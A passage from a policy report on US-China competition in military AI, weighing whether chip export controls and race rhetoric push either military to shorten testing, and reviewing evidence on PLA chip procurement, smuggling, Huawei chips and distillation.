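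China might hurry too if it expects the gap to widen, and some of its buying fits this. Andrei Chang, of the military magazine *Kanwa Asian Defence*, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had been stockpiling foreign chips and chipmaking tools since 2015, and that the October 2023 rules would therefore not affect the PLA's equipment for two or three years. But stockpiling doesn't show that controls make the PLA field systems too soon. Showing that would require a case in which the PLA put a system into service before testing was complete because it feared running out of chips. A shortage could just as easily make the PLA wait, since it can't field a large planning model without the chips to run it.

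This pressure also depends on China believing that it will fall further behind, while the argument about self-sufficiency assumes that it will catch up. Both could hold at different times or for different systems, but a government confident in its own chips has less reason to panic. At least one Chinese analyst sounded confident in 2023. Zhou Chenming, of a military think tank in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that most PLA weapons ran on older kinds of chip, and that China had developed its own substitutes for the supercomputers and language models that needed better ones. He may have sounded more confident than he was. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

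Triolo's most alarming example concerns Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use. If Beijing thought those companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. That is a reason to fear a disastrous war, but it is little evidence about whether either military would test its systems properly in the meantime.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

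Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has been the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), he wants to preserve American leadership by keeping American companies at the centre of the chip supply chain, where their sales pay for research. He has called attempts to stop the technology spreading a "loser" mentality, and comparisons between chips and nuclear bombs "lousy". The Project notes that this view suits Nvidia's business, but thinks there are real reasons to hold it.

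Researchers outside the chip industry have made a similar argument. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that cutting China off from American chips would lead it to make better chips of its own, eventually weakening American leadership. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from a technology think tank in Washington, accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls cutting off the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Allen's account of the older rules casts doubt on a military-only ban. He writes that American companies reliably obeyed a ban on military sales before 2022, but resellers inside China still got the chips to the military.

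Trump has taken several positions on selling chips to China. According to WGCU, he said on 20 November 2026 that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales, while Bessent has been more hawkish.

These arguments are mostly about markets and technological leadership. Applying them to military testing requires two further assumptions, that a China well supplied with chips would be less afraid of losing and that Washington would find it harder to describe the competition as a race. Rendall and colleagues offer some support for the second, since they take the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

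However, dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier can credibly threaten to stop supplying. Sales that give Washington more leverage also give Beijing more to fear, so the policy can't easily produce both leverage and reassurance. Washington made reassurance harder still by restricting the H20 in April 2025 and reversing itself within months. If Bresnick is right that a pause in the controls doesn't change what Beijing expects, sales would reduce the lead without reducing enmity. With the numbers in the table, D would fall to 0.2 while e stayed at 0.5, and the leader's safety level would drop from 0.6 to 0.4.

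Beijing has also tried to avoid depending on American chips. Bresnick reports that Beijing told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, while considering whether to let companies use H200s for advanced research. FDD predicts that China would use any relaxation of the controls to stockpile American chips, study them and close the gap faster. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s.

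Nvidia did find some demand in China for licensed chips, selling $2.4 billion worth from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to The Indian Express. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before. Licensed sales of the H200, which both governments have discouraged at various times, have been possible for less than a year, which is too short a trial to show whether dependence would calm the rivalry.

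### Whether anyone spends the lead on testing

A longer lead makes the leading country safer only if it uses the extra time for precautions, and supporters of controls mostly want that time for other purposes. FDD wants time to expand allied supply chains, tighten enforcement and deploy American AI. Bresnick wants the Pentagon to protect its forces against Chinese AI and to experiment with its own AI, so that it can adopt the technology "quickly and effectively". Those experiments might include careful tests, but he doesn't ask for longer tests. Allen's essay doesn't discuss testing.

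Anthropic has come closer to linking chip controls with AI testing. According to Triolo, it asked the White House in a March 2025 submission for strict chip controls and better ways to evaluate what AI systems mean for national security. Those evaluations would look for harm a model could do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but wouldn't show whether a military system works when troops use it.

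The American government's behaviour suggests that it doesn't intend to use its lead to allow more time for testing. The chip controls had been in force for more than three years when Hegseth declared in January 2026 that "speed wins". His under secretary, Emil Michael, has since claimed a lead over China of six months to a year. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must maintain their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who regards the lead as a defence will be reluctant to give up months of it for tests. Directive 3000.09 does require testing of autonomous weapons, but that requirement was set before anyone knew how large the lead would be, and it doesn't call for more testing when the lead grows.

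In describing the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent spoke of human involvement and other safeguards, but neither he nor Trump announced a commitment to test military AI. Human involvement doesn't replace testing, because a commander can approve every strike that an AI system recommends without knowing how often its recommendations are wrong.

Allen, Bresnick, FDD and Triolo also do not connect a chip control to a shortened military test in either country. They argue about chips, models and the risk of war, and any link from there to testing is an inference. Direct evidence would be something like a waiver or a tester's memorandum that gave the chip gap as the reason for cutting a trial short.

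The controls could also affect Chinese testing even if Beijing's fear of losing stayed the same. Running a large model through thousands of simulated battles requires some of the same chips that engineers use to train the next version. A PLA laboratory short of chips would have to choose between testing and training, and might test less.

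## The case that the race is exaggerated or is not the cause

Some scholars think the United States and China are not in a race, or that the race exists mainly in American speeches, although people arguing over chip controls take the race for granted. Others accept the rivalry but suspect that the Pentagon would be hurrying to field AI even without it.

### What scholars mean by an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth has to come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the rivals have to be roughly equal in strength. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, compared with more than 10 and sometimes as much as 25 per cent in an arms race. Other scholars set different thresholds, but most also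 look for an unusually fast build-up, such as the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies this definition to military AI. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, accepts that the United States and China are arguably the kind of rivals the definition requires, but finds their spending on military AI far too small to count as an arms race. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile.

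Later figures don't clearly change his conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The request grew by about 31 per cent a year but remained a tiny part of the budget. The two sets of figures evidently cover different spending, since the 2024 request is barely a third of the estimate for 2020. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

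Searches up to early December have found no comparable total for 2026. Spending would have had to change enormously to meet Wallace's threshold. If AI takes 1 per cent of the budget and other spending stays flat, AI spending has to grow elevenfold in a year to raise the total by 10 per cent.

But spending is a poor guide to testing. A race to build battleships shows up in military budgets because battleships are expensive. Skipping an operational test costs nothing and may save money, so two militaries could stop testing altogether without either budget showing it.

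Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma rather than an arms race: one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, described such a dilemma in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre warns that militaries may cut corners on testing merely because they believe they are in a race, so he advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race".

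His clearest example of shortened testing, however, involves a funding deadline rather than a rival. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. GAO found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Since a funding deadline can also cut testing short, a missed test is not evidence of a race unless something else connects the two.

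### The race to superintelligence

Much of the American talk about a race concerns superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly everything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

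Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. They found that the government was focused on spreading AI through the economy under its AI+ programme, and that nobody had found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They concluded that the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

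More recent evidence mostly supports this view. Transformer notes that the AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at either would require. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. Rendall and colleagues write that the secrecy and technology controls around AI are still far looser than those of the nuclear arms race.

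Some evidence suggests that China is still pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The five-year plan it released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, want to build AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but has not turned away from more advanced AI.

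The sceptics' case also has weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues judge only what China says and does in public, and a secret programme might leave few public traces. The sceptics are also less independent of one another than they look, because the Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite repeatedly.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true. Transformer reports a small piece of direct evidence for this. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said the declaration made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

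A country can also create a rival by developing a weapon for it to copy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argued that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. It also argued that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without secrets stolen from the project.

### The race to field military systems

The PLA may still field military AI quickly. Finding missile launchers in drone video doesn't require superintelligence. If Beijing cares less about AGI than Washington does because it would rather put existing AI to use, its armed forces are an obvious place to use it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise sets the American obsession with AGI against the several other contests China has entered. Bresnick found that DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in PLA procurement documents, which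 is evidence of military demand.

Scharre told Rodriguez that the two countries are in an "adoption competition", and that the military whose organizational culture best absorbs the technology will win. Such a competition could put more pressure on testing than a race to AGI would, because the tools already exist and militaries must decide now whether to wait for tests, while a laboratory racing to AGI is years from fielding anything.

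The distinction affects how much American officials' statements can prove. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But Ryan Hass observed in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* that the administration often uses such language to explain its drive for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Statements made for those purposes are weak evidence about why the Pentagon might shorten a weapons test. Hegseth's January strategy is much better evidence, because it is about military AI and names testing as an obstacle.

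### Other reasons for American haste

Even Hegseth might have had other reasons to hurry. Each plausible reason would leave a different pattern in the Pentagon's decisions about testing.

| If this is the main cause | We should observe |
|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | The Pentagon cuts testing most for systems meant for a war in the Pacific. Cuts follow Chinese advances and ease when relations improve. |
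| The pace of commercial AI | Cuts fall on tools built on commercial models and follow American companies' release dates. Missiles and ships keep their tests. Militaries with no quarrel with China also hurry. |
| An administration hostile to regulation and staffing | Cuts begin in 2025 and also hit civilian regulators and weapons that contain no AI. A president with different views reverses them. |
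| Lessons from Ukraine | Cuts concentrate on drones and defences against them. They begin after 2022, under both parties, and European armies make similar ones. |
| The 2026 war with Iran | Waivers begin with the fighting, cover systems used in it, and lapse afterwards. |
| Suppliers' interests | New rules match what companies asked for and remove the tests that delay sales, whatever China is doing. |

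The commercial explanation is that AI companies release new models every few months, whether or not the Pentagon is ready, so a six-month test of a chatbot may be out of date before it ends. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes the pace of AI innovation to profit and points out that the leading companies are not building weapons. But the Pentagon does not have to take each new model. Hegseth chose to require that troops have the newest ones within 30 days, and he may have done so because he feared that China would move as fast.

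Hostility to regulation would explain why the haste to field military AI resembles the administration's civilian policy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that one of Trump's first acts was to rescind President Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. Within days he told officials to change other policies that might inhibit AI development. Hegseth's order of May 2025, which reduced DOT&E to its statutory functions, fits this pattern at least as well as it fits a race. DOT&E oversees tests of ships and vehicles as well as AI, and a government worried only about Chinese AI would have had little reason to make cuts across all of that work.

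Wars also create urgency. Michael's complaint that the United States had been caught "flat-footed" on drones was about the war in Ukraine, not China's actions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies wars that are not between great powers, a category that includes an American war with Iran. It argues that such wars probably speed up military AI competition by showing what works in battle. It also suggests that they could push commanders to deploy AI before it is safe, but calls this idea plausible and highly conditional. The paper is mostly concerned with AI more advanced than today's. The war with Iran began too late to explain the cuts to DOT&E, but it could explain waivers granted during the fighting.

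Military AI suppliers have promoted the idea of a race for years. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer, Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms".

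At least once, an investor has used the China argument against a testing requirement, although a civilian one. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so the warning may not have been decisive.

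These explanations can all be partly true, and some of them depend on the rivalry. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A supplier who sells drones this way succeeds only because officials fear China. Without that fear officials would hurry less, so the rivalry would still be a cause of the hurry even if suppliers had exaggerated the danger. The same could be true of lessons from Ukraine, if the Pentagon wants Ukrainian-style drones mainly for a war over Taiwan.

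What to do about the fear depends on its cause. Chinese restraint could ease it if Chinese weapons are the cause. But if the fear comes from suppliers' advertisements, Beijing could show restraint for years without changing anything in Washington, and better intelligence about the PLA would be more useful.

### What the two governments have agreed

People who think the race is exaggerated also argue that Washington and Beijing could reduce the pressure by talking. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, for example, see strong interest in China in cooperating on AI risks, and the two governments have reached several agreements since 2024.

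In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to copy it.

Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue on AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that seems unlikely to calm fears of a race to build it.

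Their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, added little detail. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but it is a weak source, and no stronger one has confirmed that wording or described the guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The most specific military commitment is still the one on human involvement that Bessent described the next day.

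Neither government has published anything from these meetings that commits it to testing military AI, and none of the agreements includes a public way to verify compliance. Promises of human control are especially hard to check. Satellite images can reveal missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer questioned a computer's recommendation or merely approved it. The evidence would be inside command systems that both countries keep secret.

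The incident channel could help testers a little. If each military told the other about accidents with its AI, both would learn of faults their own tests might have missed. But the channel is used only after an accident, and each government decides what to report.

Scharre's 2021 proposals address the problem more directly. Governments could voluntarily describe how they test military AI while keeping technical details secret. They could also invest in test facilities and safety research, which would be more convincing than a declaration because it costs money. Hegseth's cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, signaled to Beijing that the US was less committed to testing.

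So far, the talks have not visibly slowed the Pentagon. The US government announced the incident channel on 25 September. Hegseth signed his counter-drone memorandum three days later, and his plan for an autonomous warfare command followed on 30 September. Officials had probably drafted both documents before the summit, so the dates don't prove that diplomacy is useless. But if the haste comes from suppliers or a dislike of regulation, diplomacy would probably do little to reduce it, because an agreement with Beijing would leave both causes in place.

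## What the controls have done to the Chinese military's computing

Chip controls can enlarge the American military lead only if they leave the PLA with less computing power, or weaker AI models, than it would otherwise have. Most of the public evidence on whether they have comes from procurement notices. PLA units advertise many purchases online so that companies can bid, often naming the chips they want.

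Headlines about the Chinese military "buying" Nvidia chips often rest on tenders, which are only requests and may attract no bidder. Even after a contract is awarded, the supplier may fail to deliver. Proving that a unit has the chips requires a record of receipt or an account of work that someone did on them.

### From 97 chips to 540 requests

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) gives a baseline from before the controls. Its researchers examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. They doubted that banning sales only to military buyers would work, and proposed controls based on a chip's technical features, the approach Washington took in October 2022.

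WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published a much larger study in June 2026. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a chip by model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17, so the A100 and A800 account for almost half. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA.

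The title overstates what the records can prove. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which describes the same study, notes that the records do not indicate whether controlled chips reached the military. In 2022, for example, a company called Sitonholy won a 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) contract to supply chips to a PLA cyber unit, but the records do not show whether it delivered them. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA, so the department presumably had other evidence. According to Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, the study's author, John Costello, has said the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military, which is too strong a claim to base on a set of tenders.

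Counting requests is also a poor way to measure supply. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, and a unit whose tender fails may advertise again, so scarcity can increase the number of requests. The same problem affects a claim by Datenna, another seller of Chinese business data, that PLA procurement of AI chips did not fall significantly after the 2022 controls. Datenna cites tenders from 2022 and 2023, which are better evidence of steady demand than of steady supply.

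In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick report finding hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware in thousands of AI-related PLA notices from the previous three years. In May 2025, one laboratory requested sixteen H100s. Other notices were for a server with H20s and for rented supercomputer time from a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that more access to American chips would strengthen the PLA, but they say they can't assess from these documents how many such chips it uses.

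### Better evidence that some chips arrive

*China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite ban* (2024), a Reuters report in The Japan Times, found records showing that dozens of Chinese entities, including military bodies, had bought and received small batches of restricted Nvidia chips.

The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report of 11 November 2026, says that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October for its management school, for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the university bought another two in September for its cybersecurity school. The records are of contract awards, which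 are stronger evidence of a purchase than tenders because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before they sign.

The university also rents computing power. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two contracts, each for seven months' use of a server with eight H200s. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly half the price of buying two chips outright. Renting inside China leaves customs officers nothing to intercept, because the military sends its work to the chips as data. The new American rule on foreign data centres doesn't cover servers already in China, though it may make them harder to replace.

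Patent applications are evidence of use, though only by the applicants' own account. A Reuters review from October 2025, carried by BusinessWorld, found 35 applications mentioning A100s from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities known for defence research that includes Northwestern Polytechnical. The same institutions filed 15 applications citing Huawei's Ascend chips. Separately, the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university said it had used A100s to train a system that detects targets in images taken from above.

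None of this proves that the buyers relied on smuggling, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the A100 to civilian customers in China until late 2022, and Reuters could not tell whether the chips in the patents predated the ban. But smuggling clearly happens. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found suppliers bundling restricted chips into larger contracts, mostly for buyers with ties to the government and the defence industry.

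### What the PLA wants the chips for

Few of these chips would go into weapons. Most PLA weapons run on older kinds of chip, according to Zhou Chenming, and the controls on data-centre chips don't cover those. A missile's guidance computer, for example, does a fixed set of calculations that a modest processor can handle.

Data-centre chips are used before combat or away from it. Some of the units in WireScreen's records work on simulations of nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. An institute at Northwestern Polytechnical rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which affect how easily sensors can detect an object.

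One cyber unit required its A100 servers to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Computer systems usually store a scrambled version of each password, and hashcat scrambles billions of guesses until one matches. Each chip can test its own share of the guesses without exchanging data with the others. The A800, which Nvidia built to satisfy the first American rule, has slower connections to other chips, but that would hardly have mattered for this job.

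Language models need more memory than most of these tasks, but they still don't need many chips. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* reported that Business Insider had found three PLA requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about one byte of memory for each, or about 671 gigabytes. A server with eight original H20s, at 96 gigabytes each, has 768 gigabytes, enough to hold the model with some left over for running it. A server with eight standard H100s, a stronger chip with 80 gigabytes each, has only 640, so the model would not fit on it at one byte per parameter.

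Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo has dismissed the quantities in the records, saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips. That may be true of the companies that train the leading models, but a PLA unit can download an open model, one with published weights, and run it or adapt it to military data on one server.

### How small a share the PLA needs

The known requests are tiny next to China's national supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, adds up the AI chips available to Chinese users in "H100-equivalents", where each chip counts as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's.

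| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

These numbers are rough. ChinaTalk has since rebuilt its model and now gives rented chips a smaller share. A companion ChinaTalk article reached almost the same total by estimating demand, but its estimate depends on an assumed share of China's chips working at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025,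 or roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million.

Even on a deliberately high estimate, the chips the PLA requested come to 0.3 per cent of ChinaTalk's total and about 0.45 per cent of the chips inside China. The estimate assumes that each of WireScreen's 540 requests was for a full server of eight chips, which gives 4,320. It adds 3,792 for the largest contract in the study, a cluster of 474 computers for the National University of Defense Technology, assuming that each computer also held eight chips. It counts all 8,112 as H100s, though many were weaker.

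The PLA surely buys some things without a public notice, and its most secret projects are the least likely to appear in one. But even ten times as many chips as the notices list would be only 3 per cent of the national total.

If each of the 177 records that name the A100 were for eight chips, they would cover 1,416 chips in total. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 198,000 A100s before the ban, so the resale of less than 1 per cent of that stock could have met every request.

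A ban on exports to a whole country can't easily keep chips from a customer this small. It can raise the price and make delivery uncertain, and WireScreen found both. This also weakens the suggestion that a chip shortage would make PLA laboratories test less. The PLA as a whole is not short of the few thousand chips such testing would take, provided its leaders allocate them.

### The models the PLA can get

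Training a leading model from scratch takes far more computing power than one server can provide. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, not counting earlier experiments. A server with eight of those chips would need about 40 years to do the same. Chinese companies do this training, and McFaul and Bresnick believe that companies, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA then adopts what they produce. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, a unit in Anhui province was already asking for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek's models.

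The controls therefore affect the PLA mainly through the quality of the models that Chinese companies can train. Those companies have depended heavily on foreign chips. The Wire China cites Epoch AI research finding that over 90 per cent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. If a chip shortage weakens or delays the next DeepSeek model, it will also weaken or delay every PLA tool that uses that model.

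So far, Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. That is only an indirect measure of China's progress, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months. The Pentagon's Emil Michael puts the US lead at six months to a year.

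The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the United States in language models during 2024, DefenseScoop reported. The controls were already in force then. China might have caught up completely without them, or they might have made little difference, and the size of the gap isn't enough to tell which.

Differences in how fast the two militaries adopt models could also cancel a lag this short. If the Pentagon takes a year to put a new model into use and the PLA takes six months, a Chinese model that came out four months later would still reach its users first. (These times are invented.)

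### Huawei chips and distillation

The PLA can also avoid American chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, won one of the biggest contracts. It builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips and advertises their Chinese origin. The PLA and other defence buyers have also given it contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware. In 2020, by contrast, CSET could not find any orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

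Sunny Cheung, a fellow at Jamestown who analysed several hundred tenders, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claim to rely only on Chinese hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but could not confirm the shift. If it is real, American controls are only one likely cause, because Beijing has also been pressing its own companies to buy Chinese.

Huawei could meet the PLA's known needs many times over. ChinaTalk's estimates for Huawei's two main AI chips total about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than 80 times the generous figure for PLA requests. This supports Nvidia's claim that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, although the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

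PLA researchers may keep asking for Nvidia chips because they have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to adapt them to run on Huawei chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* lists CUDA among the constraints China has not overcome, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The commission also thinks China still has much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of the export controls.

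This shortage affects the companies that train large models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on very optimistic assumptions about its factories. Bresnick's estimate for this year is lower still. Huawei may therefore make plenty of chips for the PLA's own servers but far too few for Chinese companies to train models on the scale that American companies can.

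Distillation helps developers make up for some of that shortage. They send many questions to a stronger model, collect its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. If the stronger model includes its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the steps as well. This saves much of the trial and error and computing power that went into finding those answers the first time. Chip rules don't cover distillation, because developers need only text from the stronger model.

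McFaul and Bresnick write that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories have reportedly distilled American models. The congressional commission also says that Chinese organizations use complex methods to train their models with help from leading American systems, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026).

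Distillation has limits as a substitute for chips. The copying can't start until the stronger model is available, so a company that relies on it will tend to stay behind. It also transfers only what the stronger model reveals in its answers, and an American commercial model is unlikely to reveal much about PLA tactics. A distilled model may do better on familiar benchmarks than on unfamiliar problems, in which case a four-month lag would understate the real gap. That would matter more to a military than to most customers, because an enemy tries to create unfamiliar problems.

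### Have the controls delayed anything?

No public evidence shows that the chip controls delayed any particular PLA system's entry into service. A few signs suggest some delay in research. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Costello says the controls raised the cost of acquisition at every stage. Failed tenders must have delayed some units, but nobody has published by how much.

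Delivery times would be the most direct measure. Researchers would need to track each request from the first notice to the day the unit accepted the equipment, and compare restricted chips with similar equipment that the controls don't cover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both took four months to arrive in 2021, and that by 2024 the restricted chips took a year while the other equipment still took four months. The controls would then have delayed the chips by about eight months. A late server doesn't always delay the system it was bought for, because the unit might rent chips in the meantime or be waiting for something else.

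Comparing different kinds of system would help show whether the controls are causing delays. If they are, planning tools built on large language models should fall behind schedule more often than drones with small recognition models, and the difference should have grown after October 2022. This comparison requires the PLA's project schedules, which are secret. Outsiders could at least record the version and age of the model named in each tender, which would show whether PLA users are falling further behind the American frontier.

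The November 2026 rule is another chance to measure the effect of the controls, because it threatens a large source of computing power all at once. If it works, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, and the newest model available to PLA units should be older than it used to be. If the lag stays at a few months, either Chinese companies have found other chips or a lack of chips was not what held them back.

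Studies of this kind depend on Chinese institutions to keep publishing their purchases, and publicity discourages the institutions from doing so. AFP could no longer access Northwestern Polytechnical's two notices for H200s when it checked in November, the same week Reuters reported on the university.

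## How fast China's military fields AI, and how it tests it

Pentagon leaders justify their haste partly by saying that China fields military AI quickly and under few constraints. If that is wrong, they lose part of their reason for hurrying. The argument that the two countries are in a race also depends on China responding to what the United States does.

The PLA's test reports would resolve much of the uncertainty about how fast it fields AI and how it tests those systems, but they are secret. Outsiders rely mainly on official plans, purchase notices, parades, exercises, and articles by Chinese military researchers.

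### Intelligentized warfare and three target dates

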